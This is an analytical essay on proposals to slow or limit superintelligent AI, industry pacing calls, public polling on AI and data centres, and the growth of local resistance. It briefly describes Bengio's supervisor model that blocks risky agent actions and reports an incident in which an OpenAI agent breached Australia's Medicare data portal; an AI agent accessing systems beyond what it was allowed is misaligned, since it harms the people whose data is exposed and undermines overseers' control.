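In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task and then stop. One might design a molecule, another predict its side effects and a third draft a plan for testing it, while people decide what to do with the results. Together the services could perform every kind of intellectual work, including developing new services. The proposal therefore allows superhuman performance and even automated AI research. It leaves out a single system that combines all these abilities and acts on long-term goals.

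Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a legal limit on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). Companies could still sell systems that lacked at least one of these, such as a program that is brilliant at drug design but can do nothing else. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. He would also cap the training of any model at 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of 2025 used about half that, so at recent growth rates developers would reach the cap about half a year after that run. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to train better models with the same computing power.

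Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors describe a third design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The system could also supervise an agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking any action whose risk exceeded a set limit.

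The main commercial objection is that buyers prefer systems that act. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Suppose a system takes one minute to work out what to do, and a person then takes nine minutes to check the answer and carry it out. Making the system ten times faster reduces the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1, while an agent that acts by itself can finish in about one minute. Branwen added that a system can learn more if it chooses its own experiments and sees the results.

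Demand so far fits Branwen's view. Customers already use more than half of their tokens on agents, and agents have driven Anthropic's growth. A company that sold only systems that answer questions would lose many of these customers.

Customers who want agents don't necessarily want general superintelligence, though. A programmer needs an agent that can write and test software, but it doesn't need to know any biology. Aguirre's limits could allow such an agent, and Bengio's supervisor could let customers keep more general ones, though a second model would have to run alongside them. AI companies would be harder to satisfy, because the agent most useful to them is an automated researcher. Ideally, it would be highly intelligent, work for weeks without supervision and draw on many fields, which is close to the combination Aguirre wants to prohibit.

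Companies also have a reason not to narrow their products voluntarily. One general model can serve programmers, lawyers and scientists, which spreads its development cost across all of them. A developer that replaced it with many limited systems would have to charge more or earn less, while its rivals kept selling general models. These proposals may preserve most of the value for society, but companies would still need to act together.

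### Calls from the industry for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for such joint action in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with the industry on the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that policymakers'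 reactions were mixed.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require developers of frontier models to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. The law would also slow AI that improves itself, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version.

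Such a wait would matter most when AI research was moving fastest. If a company took a year to develop each model, a 90-day wait would add at most a quarter to that time. If automated research cut development to 90 days, the same wait could double it, and a 14-day wait would add about 16 percent. The real delays would be shorter, because the company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

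Critics suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

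The charge is more convincing for audits, which Anthropic can easily afford but which might ruin a small competitor, than for a speed limit. A speed limit would mainly restrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a rival a few months behind could use the delay to catch up unless it also had to wait. Amodei may want these rules for both selfish and unselfish reasons. In the two-company example, even a company that sincerely preferred a joint pause would proceed until it had some assurance that its rival would pause too.

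Getting that assurance can be legally risky. On 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the plaintiffs treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement between competitors. Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to offer them less, and to a subscriber, a joint delay of better models could look like such an agreement.

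Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies could obey it without agreeing with each other to slow down. But companies can't pass laws, so executives who want to slow down together need support from legislators and, ultimately, voters.

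## How many people object to superhuman AI, and to what?

Most American voters agree with executives who want a slower pace. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about six in ten Americans opposed superhuman AI or wanted nobody to build it until it is safe. But pollsters often ask about AI in general. Respondents may then be thinking of a chatbot, a new data centre or a future machine that outperforms everyone, and the same person can feel very differently about each.

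### Daily life and the pace of development

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan pollster, found that 40 percent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and only 16 percent expected a positive one, according to *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026). The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025, according to *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026).

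Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which describes a yearly survey with Bentley University, shows a less steady trend. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

More people object to the speed of development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

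Most of these people want to slow AI rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll from the same week that offered four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose a conditional halt, in which companies would stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slower development to a halt, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

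### Data centres

AI data centres are less popular than AI itself. In March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 adults about an AI data centre in their area. Seven in ten opposed one, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). About half of the opponents mentioned the water, electricity or other resources it would use. About a fifth mentioned the quality of life nearby, and another fifth mentioned economic worries.

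This opposition is recent. The polling firm Change Research found that 26 percent of voters opposed local data centres in March 2025 and 65 percent did in April 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition rose from 65 percent in March 2026 to 72 percent in September, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

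Concerns about electricity bills and water supplies are not about how intelligent AI becomes, since a data centre that only streamed films would also use power and water. But wider fears also affect how people see data centres. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. Polls on data centres therefore measure some unease about AI, but nobody can say how much.

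### Superhuman AI

Few pollsters have asked directly about machines that surpass people, and those who have are not all neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which wants legal limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It gave them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about the possible benefits and dangers of both. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

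Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent expected people to keep little or no control over it.

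The newest survey asked about futures in which AI works as its makers hope. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, questioned slightly more than 2,000 adults, and Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the results in November:

| Opinion | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
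| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI even if it goes well. Only 20 percent welcomed a world without work, which AI developers often present as one of the main benefits. If so, opposition may not fade once companies show that their systems are safe, as some expect.

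The answers are not fully consistent, though. No superintelligent agents exist yet, so a button that stopped AI from advancing would prevent them. Yet 58 percent would press it and only 45 percent want no such agents. At least 13 percent of the sample must therefore have chosen to press the button without objecting to every superintelligent agent. They may have imagined a temporary stop, or they may not have connected the two questions. The imaginary button also has no drawbacks, whereas a politician who proposed a real ban would have to defend the loss of medicines and chip-factory jobs, and the fact that foreign rivals could ignore the ban.

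Majorities opposed superintelligence well before the models of 2026. In a 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation, 63 percent of American voters wanted the government to prevent it, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Poll questions have differed too much to show whether opposition has grown or shrunk since then.

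### Why polls disagree

In May 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). It was 44 percent in a Politico poll that came out the same month. Chance cannot explain such a gap. For a simple random sample,

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

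If 50 percent of the 2,000 people in a poll give an answer, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. Real polls have somewhat larger margins because pollsters adjust their samples to match the population. But a difference of 27 points has to come mostly from the questions, the answer options or how the pollsters found people.

Offering a middle answer can greatly change a poll's apparent result. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did, while 39 percent chose more harm and 9 percent more good. Quinnipiac reported no such group: 53 percent expected more harm, 34 percent expected more good and 13 percent gave no opinion. If the two samples held the same views, Gallup's middle group would split into 14 points for more harm, 25 for more good and 13 with no opinion. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac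 about daily life, but it suggests that many people counted as undecided in one poll would count as mildly in favour of AI in another.

Forced choices can also make agreement look stronger than it is. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in innovation, and 14 percent did the reverse (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). Somebody who wants both has to pick one, and "careful" is an easy word to choose, presumably even for many employees of AI companies.

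People also answer questions about things they have never considered. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act. No such law existed, but about a third gave an opinion. Superintelligence is more familiar, if only from films, but respondents may still rely on the pollster's one-sentence definition. According to the Future of Life Institute's full report (2025), 44 percent of its sample had hardly or never used AI. Their opinions may change as they learn more or hear opposing arguments.

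Question order matters for a similar reason. A person who has just thought about human extinction will probably be more willing to support a pause than one who has just thought about cures for cancer. The Future of Life Institute asked about both benefits and dangers, which is fairer than asking only about dangers. But respondents who have spent several minutes on both have thought about superhuman AI more than most voters do in a year.

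These problems make any single percentage unreliable. The finding that few people want AI development to go faster is more reliable, because their share is small in nearly every poll that offers the choice. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 2.5 percent of its 2023 sample thought development was too slow. In the same survey, 49 percent said it was too fast, whereas 72 percent in an AI Policy Institute poll preferred to slow it down.

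### People use what they say they dislike

In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while opinions of AI became more negative. Adults aged 18 to 29 are the age group most likely to use chatbots (66 percent) and to expect AI to be bad for society (48 percent).

People can reasonably object to AI and still use it. A student may believe that AI is ruining education but use it because her classmates do. If she alone stopped, she would fall behind and AI would develop at the same pace. Some employers require their employees to use it. People may also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In a Pew survey, 40 percent said that it would harm society, but 31 percent expected it to harm them personally.

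Whatever they tell pollsters, subscribers still help to pay for more capable AI.

### Does AI decide votes?

Polls in 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. The figures below come from Echelon Insights (2026), Mills, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), and EconoTimes.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
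|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | AI is the biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
| Cygnal, after the November election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Navigator Research, September | AI is a policy priority | 16% |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to their vote | 30% |
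| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Exit polls, November | AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | over 50% |

When people can name only one issue, they seldom name AI, because they put prices, health care or corruption first. In Echelon's poll, 29 percent chose the cost of living. When people can call several issues important, many include AI, although in the AP-NORC poll far fewer did so than the 85 percent who included the economy. Data centres score higher than AI in some of these polls, partly because they affect bills. Reason argues that voters who named the cost of living may have had data centres in mind, since their main worry about data centres is the price of electricity.

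Politicians may still need to address AI despite its low salience. In Cygnal's poll, voters also listed AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies. Voters can want strict rules and still choose a candidate for other reasons. AI is also becoming more salient, with Navigator's 16 percent more than double the December figure. In the local ballot measures of November 2026, where people voted on data centres separately from other issues, opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere.

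### Who objects

Young Americans' views of AI have worsened fastest. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought it did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Only 5 percent of this age group now expect AI to increase the number of US jobs over the next ten years. They have more to lose than people close to retirement because most of their working lives are ahead of them.

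The gap between the political parties depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. But Pew found in 2025 that almost equal shares of each party were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people favor neither party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither to handle AI well, and in July 51 percent told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither on AI policy. Opponents of AI therefore have no obvious party to support, and neither party can dismiss their opposition as the other side's cause.

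Gallup found no meaningful difference by income, education or age in Americans' opposition to local data centres, though 55 percent of women were strongly opposed, compared with 43 percent of men.

The widest gap in opinion is between the public and AI experts. In Pew surveys published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it. Familiarity alone does not remove the worry, since the Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI saw more of both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted stricter safeguards.

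### Other countries worry less

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a spring 2025 Pew survey of adults in 25 countries. The survey asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with roughly one in five in India and 16 percent in South Korea. The median for the 25 countries was 34 percent.

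Pew did not include China, but Edelman, a public relations firm, included it in a five-country survey later that year. In China, 54 percent of people said they embraced the growing use of AI. In the United States, 17 percent embraced it and 49 percent rejected it. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes, though optimism is also common in other Asian countries where people can speak more freely. People whose living standards have risen quickly may expect more good from new technology.

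These surveys concern AI in everyday life, so they can't show how many people in India or China would accept superintelligence. They do suggest that American voters would put more pressure on their government to slow AI down than Chinese citizens would put on theirs.

### Fear of being surpassed

Bostrom's fourth claim was that strong opposition might form once AI reaches human level or beyond, when people see superintelligence as a threat to human supremacy or survival. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of Americans were already at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Blue Rose's survey found a majority against living under superintelligent AI, an objection closer to Bostrom's other motive, the wish to keep people in charge.

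The fear came earlier than de Garis expected. Gallup finds that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and medical advice. So they are reacting partly to what they expect AI to become, as de Garis's Terrans did. About half of the people surveyed by the Future of Life Institute expected superhuman AI within five years.

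Whether AI surpasses human level also matters less to people than Bostrom's account implies. In the institute's survey, 57 percent wanted developers to halt expert-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never to build it, and 64 percent said the same of superhuman AI. An AI system that equals an expert can take the expert's job, so people who worry about work have reason to object before AI becomes superhuman.

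The public considers protecting workers and keeping AI under human control about equally important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said each was extremely or very important for the government to do. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota, raised both concerns. He said he worried mainly about AI taking jobs, including his own, but he also brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

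Many people distrust the humans who build and use AI even more than they distrust AI itself. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When it asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents that act on their own. That 33 percent is probably the best estimate of how many Americans worry most about AI itself, but it would probably have been smaller if the question had also included jobs and electricity bills.

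Companies and governments could answer some of these objections without slowing AI. A developer can pay for its own power supply, and a legislature can support workers who lose their jobs or make companies liable for harm. These measures would not satisfy people who do not want machines to surpass humans, no matter how safe the machines are or who owns them.

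## What turns disapproval of AI into organised resistance?

Millions of Americans tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence, but few have acted on that view. By contrast, hundreds of local groups already campaign against data centres, which became a national issue only around 2025. Political scientists have several explanations for why some widely held grievances produce movements and others don't.

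### Why most disapproval leads to nothing

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone who wanted the change benefits, including people who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A selfish person would compare the cost of joining in with

expected gain = loss avoided × chance that one more person's effort prevents it

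Suppose a resident values an evening at $50. A proposed data centre would lower the value of her house by $20,000, and going to a council meeting would raise the chance of rejection by half a percentage point. Her expected gain is $100, so she goes. Now suppose superintelligence would cost her $1 million, but her campaigning would raise the chance of stopping it by only one in 100 million. Her expected gain is one cent, so she stays at home.

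People also act for others. If she cared as much about the same loss to each of 300 million Americans as about her own, that tiny chance would be worth $3 million to her. This may be why the campaign against superintelligence has attracted some extremely committed people without becoming a mass movement.

A sudden disaster can turn disapproval into action. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are rare, sudden and harmful, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. After one such event, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress passed a major law on oil pollution in 1990, having argued over the issue for years.

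Political institutions also affect whether people protest. Peter Eisinger compared protests in 43 American cities in 1968 and concluded that protests were most common where government was partly open to outsiders. People who have no chance of influencing officials tend to give up, and people with easy access don't need to protest. Sidney Tarrow later stressed influential allies and divisions among the powerful, which make success look more likely.

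These theories suggest five conditions that help disapproval become organised resistance:

- a harm that people can see
- someone to blame for it
- a target within reach, such as an official who can refuse a permit
- allies in more than one party
- a split among insiders, whether in government or in the industry

### Data centres meet the conditions

People can see and hear the effects of a data centre, and may pay for them through their electricity bills. Residents near one in Michigan compared its constant noise to a vacuum cleaner running in the living room, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026). In Georgia, residents blamed data centres for low water pressure and, in one case, muddy tap water. In the region served by the eastern grid operator PJM, all customers have often shared the cost of grid upgrades for data centres, and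 some customers' bills have risen by as much as 76 percent.

Each project also has an owner, an address and often a tax break. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First, cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans blamed the same officials for closing their schools and giving billions to data centres.

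Opponents can reach those officials at a town meeting. Fortune (2026) described crowds filling municipal meetings that hardly anyone used to attend. In East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, Larry Shank told the supervisors that the proposed data centre was going in his backyard and asked whether they would want it in theirs. A petition in Prince George's County, Maryland, gathered more than 20,000 signatures in two weeks, and the county's leader then paused all data-centre development. Alberto recounts that Prince William County, Virginia, spent $1.72 million defending a 37-building project in court against county residents before giving up in April 2026. The developer abandoned the $24.7 billion project two weeks later.

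Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In Gallup's poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Spotlight PA (2026) cites another survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans were opposed, compared with 44 percent of moderate ones. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on very large new data centres, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause in connecting them to the grid.

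Republican leaders are divided. President Trump has said that the protesters are making a mistake, but some of his allies side with them. The party's Senate campaign organisation warned AI companies that Senator Jon Husted could lose his Ohio seat over the issue, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Politicians seem to have followed their voters on this. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a *New York Times* article in which the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement "bottom up" and "organic".

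Data Center Watch, a project that tracks disputes over data centers, counted 188 opposition groups in mid-2025 and 833 in 49 states by early 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

The groups often win. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Estimates of the total value differ, and they count different things. The table also uses figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

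| Period in 2026 | Projects counted | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Stan |
| April to June | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July to September | Halted | $64 billion | McLaren |
| July to September | Cancelled after local opposition | about $130 billion | Heatmap |
| January to September | Cancelled after local opposition | at least $260 billion | Heatmap |

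Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because about 40 percent of projects never disclose their planned cost. But a cancelled data centre may still be built. After Tucson's council unanimously rejected a site linked to Amazon in 2025, the developer obtained zoning from the surrounding county instead. Very large projects also make the quarterly totals volatile. The Prince William County project alone was worth more than a third as much as all the projects in the second-quarter count combined.

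### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters sided against data centres. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed charter changes in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

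Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and they were most likely to do so where opposition was already strong, so the places that held votes were not a random sample of the country. The results show that local groups could turn disapproval into votes, but a national referendum might have been closer.

The effect on candidates is harder to judge. The winners of the races for governor in Texas, Georgia and Maine had all called for a pause in construction, according to Ruddock, but they also campaigned on other issues, and very few voters told pollsters that AI had decided their vote. Before the election, Data Center Watch (2026) had found little evidence in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided races.

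Some local governments have adopted moratoriums before receiving any proposal. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one for six months after developers approached neighbouring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031. Evidently, people can be moved to resist by harm they have only seen elsewhere.

Opponents of superintelligence have no local project to reject, as opponents of a data centre do. No town board votes on whether a company may train a more capable model, and a training run makes no noise outside the data centre. Opponents of a data centre can win completely in one county without persuading the rest of the country, whereas opponents of superintelligence would have to stop every capable developer, including those abroad.

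### Do these opponents object to AI?

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, says some people with no data centre nearby now see the buildings as the embodiment of AI. "What they oppose is AI," he said, and they think blocking the buildings will stop its development (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*).

Only 8 percent of opponents in a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners said they knew of a data centre near their home. Many more probably live near one without noticing, since the Pew Research Center calculated that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. But Pew also found that living close to one made little difference to people's opinions, so direct experience can't explain most of the opposition.

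After reviewing the polls, the researcher Andy Masley concluded, contrary to Vila, that people opposed data centres mainly because of local environmental and economic harm rather than scepticism about AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults in June, and opponents who explained their view in their own words mostly wrote about water, resources and the environment. Harvard's Salata Institute found that people were also asking what it would be like to live next to a data centre.

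The Virginia researchers also asked people to rate five possible influences on their opinion, including the development of AI. Close to 80 percent said all five had played a part. AI therefore seems to influence most opponents, even though few mention it first. Opponents also have a practical reason to talk about water, since a zoning board can reject a building for draining the water supply but usually can't reject one on the grounds that its tenant may build superintelligence.

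The survey then asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical, and someone who refuses any sum may simply love the local countryside. Still, the answers suggest that developers could buy off much, but not all, of the opposition.

### Job losses anger people, but at whom?

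Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected job losses to turn the public against AI. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, they forecast that AI would take over ordinary work in several disruptive waves before it caused explosive economic growth or greatly extended human life. They argued that by then, large numbers of workers would have lost their jobs and public opinion would have undergone "a profound shift". They thought it was a mistake to assume that opinion would stay the same until then.

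Opinion has shifted, but economists have measured much smaller job losses than those in the forecast. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT appeared. The two findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they don't measure how many jobs those agents have replaced.

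People have therefore turned against AI partly because of losses they expect. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Americans earning less than $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that their experience with technology over the past 20 years has made many Americans doubt they will be among the winners. Erdil and Barnett may still be right that the largest change in opinion will follow mass layoffs.

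Actual layoffs might not produce a movement against AI, though. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in areas with more industrial robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that those more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

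Neither study found voters rallying to politicians who promised to ban robots. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) offers one reason. It found that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to favour restrictions on trade and immigration. Workers who lose their jobs rarely know how far a machine was responsible, and politicians may offer them someone else to blame.

AI companies have made themselves easier to blame than robot makers were. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A graduate who can't find work can point to that warning and blame AI, even if high interest rates are the real cause.

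Unionised workers can put pressure directly on their employers. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won limits on how film studios can use AI to write scripts. American dockworkers closed ports for three days in 2024 and later won protections against automation. Unions avoid much of Olson's problem because they already have members, dues and the power to stop work. But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Unions are rare among programmers and office staff, and AI companies are selling agents to do their work.

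### Fear of superintelligence has famous supporters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

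The campaign thus had prominent allies in both parties, and insiders were deeply split, with some of the field's founders and many employees of AI companies wanting to slow AI development. Yet it still hasn't drawn crowds like those at zoning meetings. Allies and dissenting insiders apparently can't make up for the lack of a visible harm and a target within reach.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the most powerful systems. In its first years, its protests typically drew dozens or hundreds of people. Members of Stop AI, a separate American group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. These protests won attention, but no official was responsible for granting or refusing their demands.

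Religious leaders could reach many more people, because churches already have members, meeting places and staff. In May 2025 Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That month, two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump welcoming AI that cures disease but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the statement against superintelligence. None of this has yet led congregations to campaign on a mass scale.

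### Accidents have not yet caused a mass movement

An AI disaster could give opponents the visible harm they lack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

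The breach is a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. Its direct effects were small, and officials and the public learned about it months late. It gave the government a reason to plan stricter rules, but patients had little to see or photograph. The Cruise accident in San Francisco had an identifiable victim, and the operator needed a permit, which California suspended about three weeks later.

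A serious accident has more effect when organised people are ready to use it. Police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in 1977, two years before the accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the existing movement. Alberto points out that AI has had no comparable disaster. The groups that formed to fight data centres already have mailing lists, experienced speakers and contacts with local officials, so if a disaster happens, they could turn to AI safety much faster than a new movement could form.

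### Violence and de Garis's sequence

Hugo de Garis expected public debate to grow first, then political parties, then assassinations and sabotage. The debate has spread roughly as he predicted. His "Terrans" would accuse artilect builders of selfishly risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The 2025 statement's demand for public support rests on a similar objection.

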